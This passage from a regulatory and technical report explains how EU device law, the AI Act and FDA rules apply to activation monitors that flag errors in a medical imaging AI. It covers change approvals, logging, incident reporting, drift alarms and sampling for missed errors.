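Section 17.1 also requires the manufacturer to reduce the risks from a single fault, such as a crashed monitor. Section 17.2 requires state-of-the-art practice in the software life cycle, risk management, information security, verification and validation. Manufacturers usually follow IEC 62304 to meet much of this requirement. A reviewer could cite the same requirement and ask why the manufacturer chose an activation monitor over a simpler or better-tested method, such as output confidence or an ensemble of networks.

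The EU MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk balance. This makes it harder to justify leaving a working monitor switched off. Suppose the bleeding detector meets the manufacturer's risk criteria without a monitor, and the company only logs the monitor's scores. A reviewer could ask why radiologists don't see alerts that would catch 400 of 500 errors. The company might answer that it hasn't yet proved that the alerts help. It might instead argue that the 475 false alarms would do more harm than good, but it would need evidence for that.

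Article 61 requires a clinical evaluation. The MDCG's guidance for software divides the evidence into three parts, which a manufacturer could apply to a monitor as follows:

- **Valid clinical association:** high scores go with wrong outputs in the intended patients.
- **Technical performance:** the software calculates the score correctly and displays the right alert.
- **Clinical performance:** clinicians who see the alerts let fewer errors through.

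An AUROC supports only the first part. Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation as well. A modified version of a device that the same manufacturer already sells can be exempt if the notified body accepts that the two are equivalent and the existing clinical evidence is sufficient. For equivalence, Annex XIV requires the devices to have similar software algorithms, among other features. Adding a monitor weakens a claim of equivalence because clinicians will see alerts that the older device never displayed.

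### What a notified body could ask

Annex II sets out what the technical documentation must contain. The questions below are inferences from those contents.

| Part of the file | Possible question about the monitor | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Device description | Which layer, formula and threshold does the monitor use, and who controls the underlying model? | Design specification and any supplier contract |
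| Risk management | Does the device meet its risk criteria without the monitor? Why not catch more errors with a lower threshold? | Error and alert counts at several thresholds |
| Software testing | Do alerts stay the same on all supported hardware? What happens if the monitor fails? | Repeat runs and fault tests |
| Clinical evaluation | How many wrong results reach patients with and without the alerts? | A reader study or clinical trial |
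| Instructions | Do users think that a result without an alert is safe? | Usability tests that include unflagged errors |
| Change control | How would the company notice that a new model no longer fits the monitor? | Stored test inputs and refitting records |

A reviewer could reasonably start with risk management, by asking whether the device is acceptable without the monitor. If it isn't, the notified body has to examine the evidence for the monitor as closely as the evidence for the detector. If it is, the reviewer can concentrate on false alarms and misplaced trust.

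### Approval of changes

Section 4.10 of Annex IX requires the notified body's approval for changes to a Class III device that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. The manufacturer reports the planned change, and the notified body decides whether it needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

Most Class IIa and IIb software has no such certificate for the individual device. Its manufacturer must report planned substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices it covers. The notified body's contract must also specify which design changes the manufacturer has to report. A Class IIb manufacturer should therefore check its contract before retraining a network or changing a threshold.

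The EU MDR has no equivalent of the American PCCP. A manufacturer may describe planned retraining in the original file, and this could make a later review quicker. But the manufacturer must still get approval for a change that could affect safety or performance.

The AI Act treats planned changes differently. It requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider (normally the device's manufacturer) did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

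The bleeding detector does not learn on its own. Developers retrain it up to twice a year, so Article 43(4) may not cover it. The manufacturer can instead rely on Article 3(23), whose general definition of "substantial modification" excludes planned changes.

| Rules | Retraining planned in advance | Unplanned change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American PCCP | The manufacturer may release it after the authorised tests | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | In force |
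| EU MDR, Class III | Needs approval if it could affect safety or performance | Needs approval on the same test | In force |
| AI Act | Not a substantial modification | New assessment if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Law, but applies to devices from August 2028 |

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers from the MDCG and the EU's AI Board, is the main official explanation of how the two EU laws fit together. According to Al-Faruque's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products* (2025), the document distinguishes substantial modifications from changes that the notified body reviewed at the first assessment. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy, writes in its own *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) that a manufacturer has to assess each change separately under each law.

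A planned retraining can therefore pass the AI Act's test and still need approval under the EU MDR. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI Act and the American plans as two versions of one system, in which planned updates need no new approval. For Europe, this overlooks the separate approval duty in the EU MDR.

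The paper gives good reasons for wanting such a system. It cites a finding that only 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices reported an update with new data, and reports that in July 2023 only 7 of 35 notified bodies in one survey could offer an audit within a year. González and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution detection as one way to make updated devices safer, but do not claim it would exempt a manufacturer from review.

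### When the AI Act applies to devices

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by one of the listed EU safety laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment. The EU MDR is on the list, so AI devices in Class IIa or higher are generally high-risk. This status does not change their class under the EU MDR.

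The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, and its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. In 2025, Zanon Diaz and colleagues listed European standards on logging, human oversight and accuracy as still in development.

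Devices already on sale before 2 August 2028 come under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. If one unit was lawfully on the market before then, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, notes that the regulation does not define a significant design change. Retraining a network alters its weights but may leave its architecture, inputs and purpose the same, so manufacturers can argue that retraining is or is not a significant change.

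High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. Their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. This could include devices for public hospitals, but it is unclear whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A monitor that the manufacturer claims as a risk control measure fits this definition, but one that only helps engineers measure speed probably does not, unless its failure would endanger someone. The distinction makes little difference for a monitor inside an AI device that is already high-risk, because the duties apply to the whole device. It matters more for an AI monitor inside a device whose main software is not AI.

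The same notified body can assess a device under both laws. It can temporarily check the AI Act requirements under its existing device designation, but it must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus gives codes to the technologies a notified body may assess. The bleeding detector would come under the code for image and video systems, and the medicines chatbot under the code for generative AI. A manufacturer should check that its notified body has applied for the right code.

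The European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. Guidelines on combining the two sets of risk and quality procedures are due by 1 August 2027. Until the Commission specifies those limits, a manufacturer cannot assume that meeting the EU MDR is enough to satisfy the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says that product law brings relief only where the Commission expressly grants it.

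### AI Act duties that a monitor could help to meet

**Risk management.** Article 9 of the AI Act requires a continuous process for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An activation monitor can be one of the measures, as it can under ISO 14971. But it covers only the failures it was built to detect, and it may protect some patients better than others. If the monitor catches 80% of errors overall but only 60% in one ethnic group, 40% of that group's errors will go unflagged, compared with 20% overall.

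To find such a gap, the manufacturer may need data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects strictly. The Omnibus lets providers use this data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help to identify risks and follow the system's operation. For each scan, the monitor could log the time, score, threshold, software version and any alert. Providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not require them to store activations, but without activations an engineer may be unable to find out why an alert appeared.

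The monitor's log would not be sufficient by itself, because the monitor's score could be normal even if the device sent a result to the wrong patient's record. The device also has to log relevant events outside the neural network, such as failed transfers.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, guard against automation bias, and override or stop the system. An alert from the monitor can help a radiologist notice a doubtful result, but the absence of an alert may increase automation bias. The manufacturer also has to provide a separate way to override or stop the device, because an alert doesn't include one.

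Article 15 of the AI Act requires resilience to errors and faults and an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions for use must state. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A monitor that triggers a validated fallback could be part of such a plan.

The monitor does not make the network more accurate, and it is not a complete defence against deliberate attacks, which Article 15 also covers. An attacker who can alter an image so that the network gives a wrong output may also be able to keep its activations close enough to normal that the monitor raises no alert.

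A monitor does little to help the manufacturer meet its remaining duties, which include managing its training data, writing the technical documentation and running a quality system. The scans used to fit the monitor probably need the same care as those used to train the detector.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act may be the most useful provision for manufacturers that rent a model. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus exempts makers of free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, from this duty. It also lets authorities fine companies that breach the duty.

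A device manufacturer could argue that it needs access to activations to meet its duties on robustness or oversight. The supplier could reply that output checks would achieve the same result. Article 25(4) improves the manufacturer's bargaining position but does not guarantee access, because it does not mention activations.

### The proposed revision of the EU MDR

The Commission proposed a broad revision of the EU MDR, COM(2025) 1023, on 16 December 2025. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the changes that commentators have discussed most, including lower classes for some devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification and more predictable timelines for notified bodies.

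The proposal would also introduce predetermined change control plans, which a manufacturer would agree on with its notified body. This would bring the EU much closer to the American system.

The Commission's proposal would also move the EU MDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A. For products under Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the high-risk requirements have to come through the product law itself.

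The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, but not medical devices. Disagreement over Annex I had delayed the negotiations, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. If medical devices also move to Section B, the duties on logging, oversight and robustness will apply to them only to the extent that new device rules include those duties. Manufacturers might then have one law to follow instead of two, but patients could lose protections if the new rules were weaker or late.

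The European Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted a position in the Council on 8 December, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by TÜV-Verband, an association of German inspection companies. The association welcomed parts of that position but warned of fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. Some of its members work as notified bodies, so they have a commercial interest in independent checks.

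Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and either part of the proposal could change. The table separates the law as of December 2026 from the proposals.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Now | The EU MDR's classes, safety requirements and change approvals apply | Law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping AI Act duties it will limit | Law |
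| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for device notified bodies to apply for an AI Act designation | Law |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI devices that need a notified body | Law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Law |
| Not set | The EU MDR allows agreed change control plans | Proposed |
| Not set | The EU MDR moves to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I | Proposed |

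### One retrained model from test to release

Suppose the bleeding detector has been on sale in the EU as a Class III device since 2026. In September 2028, its manufacturer retrains the network on newer scans and refits the monitor. This example uses invented figures and assumes the law has not changed since December 2026.

The manufacturer first tests the new network on 11,200 locked scans. The original network got 560 of them wrong, and its monitor flagged 448 of those errors. The new network gets 448 scans wrong, and the old monitor flags only 273 of these errors, or 61%. After refitting, the monitor flags 358, or 80%, leaving 90 errors unflagged, compared with 112 for the original network.

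The company then updates the technical documentation. It has to add the new error counts to the risk file and explain in the clinical evaluation why the earlier evidence on radiologists' responses still applies. It also changes the instructions, because radiologists should know that a smaller share of the monitor's alerts is now correct, even though the device as a whole has improved. The refitted monitor raises 538 false alarms on the locked scans, so 40% of its alerts are correct, compared with 46% before.

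The new network and the new monitor could both affect safety and performance, so the manufacturer reports them to its notified body before release. It should submit them as one change, because the old monitor misses 39% of the new network's errors. The intended purpose, inputs and architecture are the same, so the manufacturer asks for a supplement to its certificate. The notified body may agree or require a new conformity assessment. The manufacturer can also ask for the approval to cover a return to the previous pair if the new one fails in use.

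Because the detector was on sale before 2 August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only if the retraining is a significant design change. If it is, the whole device must comply, including its logs, data records and oversight features. The notified body would then also need authority to assess AI Act requirements. Its temporary authority to do so lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, according to the regulation's recitals, so by September 2028 it would probably need its own AI Act designation.

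If the manufacturer had released the same update in June 2028, it would have needed only EU MDR approval. The August 2028 date gives companies a reason to finish updates before then and to postpone later ones, even if those would make the device safer. A manufacturer that expects to retrain regularly may do better to have the device assessed under the AI Act once and describe its future retraining in the assessment file. Similar updates would then not be substantial modifications, although they could still need EU MDR approval.

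While the notified body reviews the update, hospitals continue to use the old pair. In a month of 10,000 scans, the old pair makes about 100 more errors than the new one and leaves about 20 more errors unflagged. A suitable PCCP would avoid this delay in the United States. The European review, however, gives an outside expert the chance to find a fault that those tests missed.

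## Using the monitor's records in post-market surveillance

Once a device is in use, its monitor scores every case, and the manufacturer can use those scores to learn how the device performs outside the hospitals that tested it. Articles 83 to 86 of the EU MDR require manufacturers to collect and analyse experience with a device throughout its life. American rules concentrate on complaints, adverse events and corrections. How either set of rules applies to a monitor's alerts has to be inferred.

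In the EU, the manufacturer writes a surveillance plan before launch. Boldrick and Pugh (2025) report in *EU MDCG Issues Guidance on Post-Market Surveillance Under MDR, IVDR* that the MDCG published its guidance in December 2025. According to RAPS's *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations*, the first surveillance cycle begins when the first device goes on the market and ends with a report. For a Class IIb or III device, the manufacturer must update its periodic safety report at least once a year. For the bleeding detector, that report could include the share of alerts that pointed to real errors and an estimate of how many errors the monitor missed.

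### What to log and how long to keep it

The manufacturer should log every scan, including those without an alert. Each entry should include the monitor's score and threshold, the software version, the device's result, the hospital and scanner, what the user did after any alert and, once the hospital knows it, the final diagnosis. A coded case number lets the hospital find the scan again without giving the manufacturer the patient's name.

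The AI Act sets the shortest minimum retention period, six months for logs. In its non-binding guidance on adverse events, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), FDA tells manufacturers to keep event files for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, even for events that turn out not to be reportable.

Suppose a family complains 11 months after a hospital sent a patient home with a missed bleed. If the manufacturer deleted its logs after six months, it cannot find out whether the monitor raised an alert. Keeping scores and outcomes for the expected life of the device would be safer.

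Whether to store activations is a separate decision. At 8 kilobytes per scan, 10,000 scans a month take up about 82 megabytes. A chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a month would produce about 250 gigabytes from one layer. Privacy is usually a tighter limit than storage, because activations linked to a patient are health data, and software can sometimes reconstruct a recognisable image or text from them.

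The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it. It permits the use of health data to ensure the safety of medical devices where EU or national law provides for this. In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule lets hospitals share patient data with a manufacturer for post-market surveillance, but normally only the minimum necessary.

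A manufacturer could keep the activations of all flagged scans and a random sample of the others for a year, while the hospital holds the key linking case numbers to patients. For the remaining scans, the device could add each activation to a running total and then delete it. A day's average needs only 2,048 totals and a count of the scans. If a case leads to an investigation, its activations should move to the event file and be kept for as long as that file is kept.

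### When an alert is data, a complaint, an incident or part of a trend

An alert by itself is usually only data. In the example of 10,000 scans a month, 475 of the 875 alerts concern correct results. Whether the manufacturer has to do more depends on what people learn about the case.

| Status | Example | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | The monitor flags a correct "no bleeding" result, and the radiologist confirms the result. | No report | No individual report, but the alert counts in the surveillance analysis |
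| Complaint | A radiologist writes that the monitor flags nearly every scan with calcified tissue. | Timely review to decide whether the event is reportable, with no fixed number of days | Review to decide whether it is a serious incident |
| Reportable incident | The device misses a bleed, the monitor stays silent, and the patient goes home and dies. | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 10 days for a death or unexpected serious deterioration, 2 days for a serious public health threat, 15 days for other serious incidents |
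| Trend | Confirmed errors that harmed nobody rise from 30 a month to 45. | No separate trend report, but a trend analysis can start the 5-day deadline | Trend report if the rise is statistically significant and could change the balance of benefit and risk, with no fixed number of days |

Article 87 of the EU MDR, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), sets the EU deadlines, which are maximums. Manufacturers should check for amendments in the consolidated version dated 19 July 2026, listed on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

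The FDA's guidance defines a complaint as a written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in a device after its release. ISO 13485 now supplies the definition and the basic rules for handling complaints. An automatic alert from the monitor hardly alleges a deficiency, since most alerts are false. But the FDA lists internal analyses among the sources of complaint information, so once an engineer confirms that a flagged result was wrong, the manufacturer should review it as a possible complaint.

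**Reportable events in the United States.** The current rule, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, requires manufacturers to report when information "from any source" reasonably suggests that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Indirect harm from a wrong diagnosis counts, as does harm that the instructions warned about. Stating a 5% error rate in the instructions therefore does not excuse the manufacturer from reporting a death.

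Near misses are harder to classify. Suppose an alert prompts a radiologist to reread a scan and find a bleed that the device missed. The FDA considers a malfunction reportable even when someone intervenes before it causes harm, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. It defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, including claims in the labelling, or otherwise to perform as intended. A device that gets one result in 20 wrong meets a specification of 95% accuracy, but it still failed to find the bleed. The FDA's guidance does not resolve whether a miss within a device's known error rate is a malfunction.

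A manufacturer can decide in advance how to treat such cases. It might treat an isolated harmless error within the stated rate as data, and a result sent to the wrong patient's record as a malfunction. If the manufacturer claims that a monitor catches at least 75% of errors, but it catches only 60% in use, the monitor has also failed its specification. If a doctor or another qualified person concludes that an event is not reportable, the manufacturer must keep the information used to make that decision.

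Under the EU MDR, serious incidents include those that might have led to death or serious deterioration in health, so a near miss could qualify. If a manufacturer is unsure whether an incident is reportable, Article 87 still requires the manufacturer to report it by the deadline.

**Trends.** Article 88 of the EU MDR covers increases in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents and expected side effects. A draft of the MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025) adds "expected erroneous results" for laboratory tests, which come under a separate regulation. The EU MDR has no such category for imaging software, so it is unclear whether a detector's errors count as incidents when they stay within the stated rate.

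In its surveillance plan, the manufacturer sets the method and observation period for detecting a trend. If it expects 30 harmless errors a month, chance alone would produce 45 or more in only about 0.6% of months. But staff who checked twice as many scans in a month would find more errors even if the device had not changed, so the plan should compare errors per scan checked. Under a draft template from the European Commission, trend reports go through national systems until the vigilance module of the EU database Eudamed becomes mandatory.

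If an American manufacturer lowers the alert threshold at every hospital to reduce a health risk, it must also report this correction to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it, under eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*. In the EU, the manufacturer normally has to report such an action before taking it, unless the matter is urgent.

An American hospital must report a device-related death or serious injury to the manufacturer within 10 work days of learning of it. It must also report deaths to the FDA by the same deadline.

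### Checking the scans without alerts

Reviewing only flagged scans shows how often alerts are right, but not how many errors the monitor misses. In the monthly example, 100 of the device's 500 errors are among the 9,125 scans without an alert, so this review would not find them.

Reviewers who check only flagged scans can mistake a decline in the monitor for an improvement in the device. Suppose the monitor's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% while the device still makes 500 errors. Reviewers would find 300 errors instead of 400 and might conclude that the device had become more accurate, although the number of unflagged errors had doubled from 100 to 200.

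To detect this, the manufacturer can have experts check a random 500 of the 9,125 unflagged scans each month. They would find about five errors on average, though the count could easily range from 1 to 10 by chance. Finding five would suggest about 91 missed errors in the whole month, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 30 to 210. The monitor's sensitivity could then be from about 65% to 93%.

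Pooling the results narrows the range. After 12 months and 6,000 checks, the experts would have found about 66 errors, enough to estimate the monitor's sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points. The checks would take about 500 hours if one expert spends five minutes on each scan.

A manufacturer can raise an alarm sooner if it looks only for a large change. Over three months, experts would normally find about 16 errors in 1,500 checks. If the monitor's sensitivity fell to 60%, they would find about 33. An alarm set to sound at 26 or more errors would detect this fall about nine times in ten, and would sound in about 2% of three-month periods without a fall.

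Choosing more scans with scores just below the threshold finds more errors but makes the overall estimate only modestly more precise. In the earlier table of score groups, three groups fall below the original threshold, with error rates of 5%, 1.5% and 0.3%. Checking 135, 150 and 215 scans from these groups, respectively, would find about 10 errors instead of five. After weighting for group size, the margin around the estimated 100 missed errors would shrink only from about 83 to 71. The experts still have to check scans from the lowest-scoring group, because the monitor gives the least warning of errors there.

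### Drift alarms from pooled activations

Because a drift alarm pools many scans, it can detect a shift too small to see in any one of them. In the earlier example with two activations, the second had a variance of 0.25. If a scanner's software update shifts that activation by 0.2, the shift alone adds only 0.2² / 0.25 = 0.16 to a scan's score, far below the threshold of 6.

Now suppose the manufacturer averages the activations of a day's 333 scans. Random variation in the average is much smaller, so the drift score multiplies the squared distance by the number of scans:

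T = n (h̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̄ − μ),

where h̄ is the day's average, n is the number of scans, and μ and Σ are the stored mean and covariance. The same shift now adds 333 × 0.16, or about 53, and easily exceeds the threshold.

With 2,048 activations, however, T averages 2,048 on a normal day and varies by about 125 in either direction, even if the activations fit the formula perfectly. An increase of 53 would fall within this variation. Testing a few chosen directions, or the distribution of the monitor's scores, may work better.

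Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79,

or 79%. A manufacturer that ran this test separately for 20 hospitals would expect about 30 false alarms a month.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Limiting each day's false-alarm rate to 0.17% lowers one hospital's chance of a false alarm during a month to about 5%. The correction also makes drift harder to detect. A shift that the original test would catch on 80% of days would trigger the stricter test on about 33%. For a lasting shift, the average time to the first alarm rises from just over one day to about three. That delay may be acceptable for a gradual change but not for a dangerous software fault.

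Simulations in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) show that the number of false alarms depends heavily on the choice of test. Singh ran five drift detectors for 30 simulated days on income data that did not drift, so every alarm was false. The population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each of 10 ranges, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day and on 29 days with 100. With 200 cases a day, it raised alarms on fewer than two days on average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, averaged fewer than 0.5 days with false alarms out of 30 at every daily batch size.

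A hospital that performs 300 head scans a month would need 20 days to collect 200. A low false-alarm rate is also not enough. In Singh's tests with simulated drift, a detector called maximum mean discrepancy raised few false alarms but missed nearly all the drift.

Singh's evidence on the Bonferroni correction is weaker. The paper states that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its detailed results list identical counts with and without the correction. The simulations also used no medical data or activations. They drew each day's cases from the reference data, so those cases probably vary less than a hospital's scans.

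### Performance loss without an alarm

A drift detector can also fail to raise an alert while a device's performance declines. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, trained a model on a mental health survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment. They then simulated a change in which people whose mental health affected their work became less likely to seek help. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

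None of the three kinds of unsupervised monitor, which don't use correct answers, gave a reliable signal. One raised scattered alerts, but it also did so when there was hardly any drift. Another, which reconstructs the data from a compressed version, never raised an alarm. This is expected because Lafrance and colleagues deliberately left the inputs unchanged and altered only the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer.

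An activation monitor can't detect a change in which results count as correct if the inputs keep the same distribution. A network with fixed weights computes its activations from the input, so their distribution stays the same too. Suppose radiologists adopt a new guideline and start reporting tiny bleeds they used to ignore. The mix of scans and activations doesn't change, but more of the device's "no bleeding" results are now wrong. Only a comparison with newly adjudicated cases can reveal these errors.

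Drift can also change what a score means without affecting how well it ranks cases. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of models that predict kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate. An activation monitor could similarly keep its AUROC while its alert threshold no longer corresponded to the intended 2.4% chance of error.

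### A proposal for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that manufacturers should replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. Their proposal separates two questions that drift alarms often mix up. The manufacturer first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin:

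M₀ − M₁ > τ,

where M₀ is performance before deployment, M₁ is performance now and τ is the largest acceptable loss. If the second test also finds a problem, the manufacturer looks for the patient groups it affects.

For the bleeding detector, M₀ might be 95% accuracy and the margin τ 2 percentage points. If accuracy had fallen to 91%, experts would need to label about 1,100 randomly chosen scans to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss exceeded the margin. Dolin and colleagues recognise the shortage of correct labels as an open problem and suggest having experts label the cases where the model is most uncertain.

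The manufacturer should run the second test on a random sample every month rather than wait for a drift alarm, because the survey simulation shows that performance can fall without triggering one. The proposal excludes language models, and Dolin and colleagues do not test it on a medical device.

A 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a post-deployment surveillance plan. The review concerned gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have had plans they did not disclose. The figure is still a reason for hospitals to ask about surveillance before buying a device.

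The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a research programme to develop monitoring methods, with projects on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, monitoring data drift and performance, and evaluating models across hospitals. An activation monitor could fit the project on out-of-distribution inputs. The hospital project uses federated evaluation, in which each site generally tests the model on its own data and shares only the results. This could reduce the need to send activations to the manufacturer. Manufacturers have no duty to use the research tools the programme produces.

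### Whether the records create a legal burden

A manufacturer might worry, with some reason, that a monitor will document failures that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The FDA generally considers a manufacturer aware of an adverse event as soon as any employee is, and its inspectors may read and copy the event files. A patient's lawyer could also seek the records in court.

One serious event can greatly increase the number of reports a manufacturer must file. Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, the FDA presumes it is likely to do so again and expects a report each time it recurs. If the manufacturer classified a certain kind of missed bleed as a malfunction and the monitor revealed 40 a month, the manufacturer might have to file 480 reports a year. A competitor without a monitor might file only a few, and its device would look safer in the FDA's public database.

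A manufacturer can ask the FDA to accept quarterly or annual summaries instead of individual reports. It can also stop reporting a malfunction if two years pass without another death or serious injury from it, or ask to stop sooner if data show the risk is remote. Submitting a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the event, and the FDA removes trade secrets and patients' identities before publishing it.

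A score that no employee has read probably does not start the 30-day reporting deadline, but leaving the log unread is a poor defence. The EU MDR requires manufacturers to actively gather experience with their devices, and the AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk devices. Once an event is reportable in the United States, the manufacturer must investigate its cause and submit the required information that it holds or could obtain by testing the device. If a patient dies and the log contains three months of unread warnings, the manufacturer will be in a worse position than if it had investigated them.

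The records can also help a manufacturer correct a problem earlier. Suppose a scanner update raises the bleeding detector's errors from 500 to 1,000 a month, and radiologists miss 10% of the extra errors, leaving 50 more uncorrected each month. If the manufacturer finds the problem through the monitor after one month, when it would have taken six months to find through complaints, acting on the records prevents about 250 uncorrected errors.

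To keep the work manageable, the manufacturer should write its rules for classifying alerts before launch, name the person who reviews the alerts, and record why it did or did not report each confirmed error. It should also publish error rates alongside the number of scans checked, so that hospitals can tell a device with more failures from one whose manufacturer looks for them more carefully.
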